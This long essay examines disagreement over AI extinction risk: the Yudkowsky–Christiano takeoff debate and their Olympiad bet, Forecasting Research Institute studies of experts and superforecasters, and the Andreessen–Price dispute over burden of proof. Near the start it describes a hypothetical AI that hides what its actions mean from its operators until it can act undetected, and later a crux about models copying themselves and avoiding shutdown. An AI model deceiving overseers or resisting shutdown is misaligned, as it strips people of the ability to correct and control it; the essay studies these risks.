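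Empiricists rely on experience of today's AI, which is a good guide to later AI only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky thinks they may not be. In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano, he imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught. A slightly better AI can hide everything, so it acts. Anyone who had studied only the first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the second. Experiments are a good method if AI improves gradually, because there will be time to notice and correct such mistakes, but there may not be time if it improves abruptly. So experiment and abstract theory each look best in the kind of future their supporters already expect. Hume himself argued that we can't use the past success of learning from experience to show that it will go on succeeding, unless we assume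 that the future will resemble the past.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar problem with what to treat as the default. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of our impact. Christiano had anticipated this and argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky complained that the essay assumed smooth progress and then showed only that each counterexample might not apply. Someone could write an essay that assumed sudden progress and showed only that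 each of Christiano's examples might not apply.

This criticism is only partly fair. Christiano did give a reason for treating AI differently from evolution, and Yudkowsky could dispute that reason directly. But if neither man can justify treating his own view as the default, neither can defend it just by showing that the other's arguments are inconclusive.

### Overconfidence and false modesty

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacked what he called modest epistemology, roughly the view that people should hardly ever trust their own reasoning over the judgement of experts or of people in general. This view resembles a sweeping version of the conciliatory views that Christensen defends. In 2021 Yudkowsky placed Christiano's essay within this "Modesty worldview", because it seemed to assume that nobody could find a valuable route to advanced AI before a crowd of competitors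 had invested in it. He thought much of the history of technology contradicted this assumption. The Wright brothers, for example, accounted for very little of the world's spending on transport.

Yudkowsky made a more personal version of the charge against Ngo, saying that Ngo wanted "public obeisance", a show of humility that would not change what anyone ought to conclude. Yudkowsky also said that he found "epistemic helplessness" painful even to type. Ngo replied that he had never recommended helplessness, and that he had pointed out a warning sign which Yudkowsky was ignoring while denying that such signs existed. Ngo later wrote that he shared many of Yudkowsky's frustrations with modest epistemology, and that he was defending "epistemic rigour", which would be valuable "even if you're the only person in the world". This is a good answer, because modesty in the sense Yudkowsky attacked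 is about how to weigh one's own opinion against other people's, and Ngo's worry about elegant theories would apply even to someone who had never met anyone else.

Ngo also explained why he wanted predictions. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, he felt as he would if the financier George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. He couldn't tell whether the idea was definite enough to imply anything, and an impressive advance prediction would be evidence that it was. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating a way of organising knowledge, like arithmetic or probability, as if it were a physical theory like Newton's. He thought Ngo should have been asking how we know that real AI will be close to the abstraction. Ngo agreed that this was the next question, but said he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense.

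Yudkowsky's strongest complaint was about double standards. Ngo had asked him to respond to Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions the theories in it had made. He suspected that people make such demands only on "incredibly selective occasions". If Ngo had demanded a record of predictions from only one side, he would have given the other the kind of exemption that makes people look arrogant. The complaint has less force against Christiano, who offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology.

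Yudkowsky kept saying that events such as the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, had taken people with views like Christiano's by surprise. Christiano objected that to make this claim, "you've got to be able to say something in advance". Yudkowsky answered that Christiano was free to publish his forecasts for the next five years and take the credit if they came true, whether or not anyone bet against him. Christiano later conceded that if betting wasn't a good use of their time, he had been wrong to claim the "epistemic high ground".

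It is hard to call any of the three arrogant on Tanesini's account. They answered each other's questions for hours, and Yudkowsky volunteered several of his own mistakes, including some from 2008. He was least fair when he attributed disagreement to something other people lacked. He wrote, for example, that the sort of person taken in by Christiano's essay was the sort who had been taken in by Hanson. A reader who found the essay convincing could not learn from this what was wrong with it.

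### Looking for a bet

Both Yudkowsky and Christiano thought recent history supported them. Yudkowsky said the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. Christiano said any predictions about those years that one could draw from Yudkowsky's views were more wrong than right. They judged the same events by different standards, as Cain and Abel did. Even a graph might not have helped, since in the follow-up discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), Christiano was still asking whether Yudkowsky expected a noticeable jump in the quality of chess programs when they began to use neural networks. Christiano wanted to bet partly because he didn't trust his own hindsight. He often saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, but more that looked like evidence against him, and he couldn't be sure what Yudkowsky's view would have predicted.

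Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until the world abruptly began to end, and Christiano expected smooth growth that would eventually transform it. They considered betting on the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano expected it to grow smoothly and Yudkowsky was willing to bet on jumpier growth, but they couldn't agree on how to measure it.

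Longer-range bets were lopsided because Christiano could win while there was still time to enjoy it, whereas Yudkowsky could be proved right only when the world was about to end. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a better than 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045, which would win him such a bet. Yudkowsky's view was still open to refutation, since he said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years of AI that dramatically increased world output, though he would not treat even that as proof that he was wrong about the danger.

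### The Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would be able to win gold, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had given at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

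The stake was "epistemic credit", measured by the ratio of the probabilities the two men had assigned to the outcome. This ratio shows how much the result favours one of them over the other.

- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 16 to 8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. This is one bit of information. Someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much.
- If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. This is about an eighth of a bit.

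A commenter objected that a factor of two was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely. Christiano largely agreed and wrote that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had the same time as human contestants, read the official problem statements, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google reported a gold-level result within days.

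It was not entirely clear whether this met the terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while the bet, as Christiano understood it, required an AI built before the contest. Christiano had said on the page of a Manifold prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he hoped both the market and the bet would follow the stricter wording. The market resolved to yes. One commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed it, and another had by then lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

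Christiano had said in advance that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also suspect that he was overconfident in his forecasts generally. But he thought the bet mainly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. The result would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth where many companies compete, he thought, because few people had invested in programs that prove theorems.

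Yudkowsky was less specific about what winning would show. He stressed that they settled on this bet only after he had named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. He didn't say how a loss would change his mind, and since he gave himself a 16% chance of winning, a loss would have been little evidence against his view.

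The result doesn't favour Yudkowsky's theory in particular. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have given even more than 16%. If he was right, many of them would have beaten him too, without any views about consequentialism. The result also doesn't clearly show that progress is abrupt. A believer in smooth progress could cite the AI that reached silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before gold, as an intermediate step. A believer in sudden progress could answer that OpenAI's best theorem-prover had solved just two Olympiad problems by early 2022.

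Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement doesn't meet Lynch's non-arbitration condition, because they shared the standard that a forecaster earns trust by giving higher probabilities to what actually happens. Christiano also accepted a result that went against him. They lacked a question that would test their main disagreement soon enough, much as Galileo and Bellarmine lacked a demonstration. By Christiano's own figures, the Olympiad was relevant to how abruptly AI would arrive, but neither man had said that a gold medal would change his view of whether AI would be dangerous.

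## AI specialists and superforecasters on the risk of extinction

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for questions that would test their disagreement and agreed on a single bet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has also looked for such questions, with more people and a more structured process. In 2022 it ran a tournament about threats to humanity, and in 2023 a smaller study about AI alone. In both, superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on past short-range questions, argued with people who took the risk from AI seriously. Most of the superforecasters thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction this century.

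### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants competed in teams for cash prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions.

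In 2022, the organisers could not yet reward participants for accurate forecasts about 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they took participants through four stages of discussion and, besides rewarding accuracy, also gave them an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The AI experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, whether or not it caused extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. Yet the groups often agreed about what AI would do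 in the next few years.

Critics offered simpler explanations for the disagreement than a clash of principles. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never seriously engaged with the arguments about AI, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, better specialists and more time should have brought the groups closer together.

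### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

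The method is called adversarial collaboration. Opponents have to show that they can state each other's case fairly, and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

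The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stays below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 0.1%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Five sceptics had raised their forecasts, four had lowered theirs, and another had corrected a typing error.

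The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. The final forecasts also varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant nearly agreed.

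There was little support for the critics' explanations. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had argued. The concerned knew the sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The sceptics knew the concerned thought that nobody could yet make AI reliably safe and that competition would make developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, but they doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem.

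### What a good crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 of these into questions meant to take about ten minutes each, and four into questions meant to take about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated each person's implied forecast of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

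They scored cruxes in two ways. The *value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. It is the percentage of her uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe that the answer would remove on average. For example, she might give catastrophe a 25% chance and think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will drop to about 6%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to about 30%. This event scores only about 5%, although it may sound very informative. Participants' best cruxes had similar scores, with a median of 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

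Sceptics could not expect their forecasts to move far in absolute terms. A consistent person's forecast today is the average of the forecasts she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have them. So if she now puts the risk at 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or more.

The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, no other crux due to be settled by 2030 would narrow their disagreement more.

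Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. The table shows the chance each would give to an existential catastrophe.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the testers find these abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart. The crux is still expected to narrow their disagreement, because the testers will probably not find them and Yael will then worry less. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combined into about 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by this combined probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the best crux removes 5.35% of the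 disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 points.

Yael and Blake can expect even this small convergence only if dangerous abilities are less likely to appear than Yael thinks. If the chance of finding them really is 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her present forecast already takes into account what she might learn.

Other events would have moved people in different directions. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no connection. Some reasoned that people who could get so much work out of AI must have it under control, while others thought that an AI capable of so much work would also be capable of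 great harm. Both the concerned participants and the sceptics were divided on this.

### Whose change of mind would count

Among the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would by then put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would say that their own estimate had halved. The five included Christiano, Ngo and Soares.

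The concerned would have learned a little from hearing that the superforecasters had changed their minds. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from hearing the same about the alignment researchers, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered said the news would leave their forecast unchanged. One of them, Gus, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and added that it would depend on why they had changed their minds.

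Like Cain and Abel, each side seems to be judging the other by its own standards. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a milder interpretation, in which people treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If Gus trusts how superforecasters reason, whatever alarmed them would probably alarm him too. He cannot assume this about people whose current reasoning he thinks is poor. But he thinks it is poor partly because of what they conclude about AI, so his reason for ignoring them is not fully independent of the dispute. The concerned have the same problem when they discount the superforecasters.

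There were some signs that the two sides charged each other with arrogance. Blake thought the concerned team spent too much time in "silos" with people who agreed with them. When the organisers asked for the concerned side's best arguments, Blake wrote one in that side's voice that began by complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Yet seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and only one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were not. A charge of arrogance would be hard to support on Tanesini's account, because people on both sides answered questions for weeks and many called their own forecasts speculative.

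### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer time. These were human extinction caused by AI (by accident, on purpose or through human misuse), a fall of at least half in the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that at least one of these happens in each period.

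| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole period, the concerned gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. They disagreed mainly about when it would happen. The concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

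The two groups disagreed about the risk of extinction even though both expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, and thought AI would master physical work later than mental work. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist this century without being widely used, perhaps because it cost too much or people decided against it.

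The groups still disagree substantially. Two people can give the same total even if one fears extinction and the other fears widespread misery. On the chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, a 600-fold difference. Still, the thousand-year forecasts show that the sceptics can imagine AI becoming dangerous, and several of them said that a 1% risk was already far too high.

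### Which claim is extraordinary

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups had "fundamental worldview disagreements" that went beyond AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone within a century, because humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

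Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the groups also calculated the risk in opposite ways. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. In an invented example, if extinction requires four things to go wrong and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. If survival requires three things to go right and each has a 90% chance, humanity has about a 73% chance of surviving, so the risk is about 27%. These results are about as far apart as the two groups' estimates were, even though none of the individual guesses sounds extreme.

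The groups had a shared standard for this, since both accepted the rules of probability. Each figure in such a chain has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and the list must not leave out other routes to the same result. Anyone who does both calculations correctly must get the same answer. A participant who got 0.16% one way and 27% the other would know that some of her guesses were wrong, but not which ones, and she might well keep those that fitted what she already expected.

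The comparison with other species can also be checked. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other animals had died out following the arrival of humans. This was only one person, but it shows that a fact can change a starting point that looks like part of a worldview. It is harder to say whether the extinctions of other species are a better comparison than the Y2K computer bug, which one sceptic mentioned as a disaster that never came. Each group relied on its own sense of which cases are alike, and they could not use the saying about extraordinary claims to choose between the comparisons.

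### How deep the disagreement goes

The two groups meet Lynch's condition of a shared goal, because both want the right probability for the same event. Their methods also compete, though less sharply than those of the physicist and the oracle's client. Both groups used both methods, but the concerned put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics on extrapolation from similar past cases. The concerned knew that people have often predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out not to matter much, and the sceptics knew that no past case is a perfect guide and that big changes sometimes come quickly.

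A defence of ranking track records above theories, or theories above track records, can easily become circular. A sceptic who says that elaborate theories about the future usually fail is relying on a track record. Someone more concerned about extinction who says that track records mislead when something truly new appears is relying on a theory about novelty. But the circularity is only partial, because each side can give reasons the other would recognise. The concerned give some weight to the failed predictions that sceptics cite, and sceptics have to admit that some sudden changes did happen.

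Non-arbitration is the condition that this dispute least clearly meets. Nearly all the sceptics said they would worry more if testers found the dangerous abilities, and on average the concerned would worry less if nobody found them by 2030. The two groups therefore share a standard, but applying it would remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement. None of the cruxes comes close to settling the dispute, so the condition may still hold. Perhaps the dispute is best described as a sub-principle disagreement, in Smith and Lynch's sense. Both groups believe in learning from similar cases and listening to good reasoners, but they disagree about which cases are similar and who reasons well.

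### Simpler explanations

The sample was small, and most cruxes did not score reliably better than others once the researchers allowed for chance. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly. Most of the sceptics had already spent months in a tournament designed to change minds, and their forecasts were still below 1%, so the study may underestimate how easily argument would persuade other sceptics. This selection makes the result a poor guide to specialists and forecasters in general, but it does less to explain why 22 people who understood each other so well kept their views.

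Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether fewer people, meeting in person over a longer period, would do better. They also noticed that the sceptics were more punctual and spent longer on each question, and they wonder whether differences in personality or professional training affect how much people trust theory. They do not rule out that people reasoned towards the conclusions they wanted.

A more serious problem is that the outcome is so far away. Most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions that resolve within two years. Nobody has shown that people can predict technology many decades ahead, or say accurately how a future event would change their minds. One question in the study asked participants how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median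 answer was that the incidents would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. One person said 90% and another 6%.

Forecasts this unstable are weak evidence that the forecasters hold fixed principles. But the disagreement may depend on both how far off the outcomes are and the forecasters' worldviews. When people can't check their forecasts against results, they have little to rely on except their sense of what normally happens, and the two groups differed about that.

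### How the forecasts have done so far

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening when it did, and the experts 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8% in his bet with Yudkowsky. Across this question and three on tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

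The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue.

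The groups' views of AI's progress have probably moved closer together since then. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, though not the same set of people as in 2022. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

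The superforecasters also expected faster progress over the next few years than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters' estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 had risen about twice as much as the experts' estimate. If an expectation of slow progress was one of the sceptics' main reasons for not worrying about extinction, that reason is now weaker. But the institute's post on the survey gives no forecasts of extinction, so we cannot infer that the superforecasters now worry more. Nearly 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

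The institute has scored forecasts from the tournament but not the 2023 cruxes, most of which resolve in 2030. Judging them may cause new disputes. James, one of the sceptics, pointed out that a model might only barely have the three dangerous abilities, and that the METR question didn't require it to use them or to harm anyone. "Avoiding being shut down" could mean renting space for spare copies on several companies' servers, or something much harder, such as breaking into a guarded data centre. Someone who expects dangerous AI will probably imagine the worse version when she forecasts, and may think the milder one should not count.

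### Why short-range accuracy may not settle the matter

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on any of the long-range risks. We therefore can't settle the disagreement about extinction by believing the most accurate forecasters.

The "nothing changes" rule does well whenever things change slowly, and it would go on doing well until the day before a catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe was. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the risk of sudden breaks. The Olympiad result also gives little support to those who are concerned about extinction. The experts were less surprised by AI's abilities, but in 2023 the sceptics already expected very powerful AI this century and still gave extinction a tiny chance. Faster progress undermines the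 sceptics' view that danger is centuries away, but it does not show that an AI would want to kill anyone or be able to.

Even the final outcome might teach us less than expected. Suppose somebody equally trusts the median sceptic, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant, who puts it at 20%. If none happens, she should favour the sceptic by 99.88 to 80, or about 1.25 to 1. That is only slightly stronger evidence than Christiano would have had if no AI had won gold. A catastrophe would favour the concerned participant by more than 160 to 1, but few people, if any, would survive to learn from it.

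More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute can then check whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who predict badly. Even if they do, skill at forecasting eight years ahead may not carry over to forecasts for the end of the century.

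## The public dispute over who must prove what about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 study to help opponents understand each other. Nobody organises the public argument about AI this way, and much of it is about who has to prove what. Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, thinks people who predict catastrophe must make testable predictions. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks anyone who dismisses the danger needs an extremely strong case.

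### Two rules about the burden of proof

Andreessen explained his view on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many AI researchers and executives. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break these interviews down into premises and conclusions. The supplement to their revised version of September 2026 reconstructs Andreessen's argument roughly like this:

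1. Arguments that AI threatens human existence make no testable predictions, and nothing could show them to be false.
2. Claims of this kind are religious speculation, not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it astray.
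5. So they are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

Andreessen did not say that the claim about AI is extraordinary. The language models added this premise because his argument depends on it, and it is the point on which the forecasters disagreed.

Answering step 4 requires no special theory of evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, recall King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. An AI could likewise be brilliant at carrying out an instruction that its makers had worded badly, because being clever about means is consistent with pursuing the wrong ends.

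The other steps concern the burden of proof, which Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts on the other side. He holds that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat people as possible heart attack cases even though many turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both places, the burden of proof is set to avoid the more serious mistake.

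Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA launched, the seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, but its engineers thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

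Neither man can prove his rule to someone who rejects it outright. Andreessen's rule does not itself make a testable prediction. He could say that testable theories have served us better than untestable ones, but we know how well the testable ones have done only by testing them. Price's examples are all disasters that followed a warning, and he does not count the warnings that people ignored without harm.

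Price's rule has a better defence, though, because most people already follow it. Anyone who insures a house against fire pays to guard against something she doesn't expect to happen. If Andreessen insures his house, Price can give him a reason for the rule he would recognise.

### What to believe and what to do

The insurance example also shows that Andreessen's rule about what to believe needn't conflict with Price's rule about what to guard against. A homeowner can believe that her house won't burn down and still insure it.

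An invented example shows how far this could reconcile the two sides. Suppose an AI catastrophe would destroy 10,000 units of whatever we value, and a precaution would halve the chance of catastrophe. The table uses the median forecasts from the end of the 2023 study.

| | Sceptic (0.12% risk) | Concerned (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss the precaution prevents | 6 units | 1,000 units |
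| Precaution that costs 1 unit | Worth it | Worth it |
| Precaution that costs 100 units | Not worth it | Worth it |

These two people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 160, yet both should pay for the cheap precaution, such as independent testing of new models. They still disagree about the expensive one, such as halting development everywhere. They could also disagree about precautions because they value the loss differently. If the sceptic counted all the people who would never be born and put the loss at ten million units, she should pay for both precautions.

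Some critics are making a claim about what to do, though they seem to be denying the risk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. According to it, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and draws politicians towards distant problems, so present harms such as biased systems and misinformation get less attention.

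They reply that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that many academics and campaigners with nothing to sell also signed the best-known public statement about extinction. They add that extra money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about these dangers, but anyone can check the argument against budgets and laws. Someone could accept or reject the Distraction Argument whether they put the risk of extinction at 5% or at zero.

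Price and Andreessen still disagree about where the probabilities come from. An old objection to rules like Price's is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that this is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. But Andreessen would say that a claimed probability with no tested model behind it is not evidence, so Price's answer assumes what Andreessen denies. Price's second answer is that people who manage risks often have only rough, disputed estimates from experts, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

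This second answer is hard to escape. Andreessen might refuse to name any probability, on the grounds that nobody can know it. But the cheap precaution in the example is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. If he turns it down, he is acting as if the risk were lower than that, and he has no tested model for that either.

Andreessen has a better argument about the harm of delay. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes him and his allies as believing that AI can solve otherwise intractable problems, so slowing it down blocks progress that would save lives. If they are right, precautions can also be fatal, and Price's rule applies to both sides. Price could reply that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction, although the people who died waiting could not recover either. But a forecast of abundance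 is as untested as a forecast of doom, and someone who demands tests only of the second is exempting his own view from that demand.

### How much of the dispute is about evidence

It would be useful to know how often public disagreements about AI come down to rules like these. In the first version of their study, Truong and colleagues analysed 463 episodes of the podcast. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction in pairs and looked for the earliest point where each pair diverged. The speakers mostly disagreed about how AI will behave, especially about whether designers can control a complex system or whether it will develop properties nobody planned. They rarely disagreed about values.

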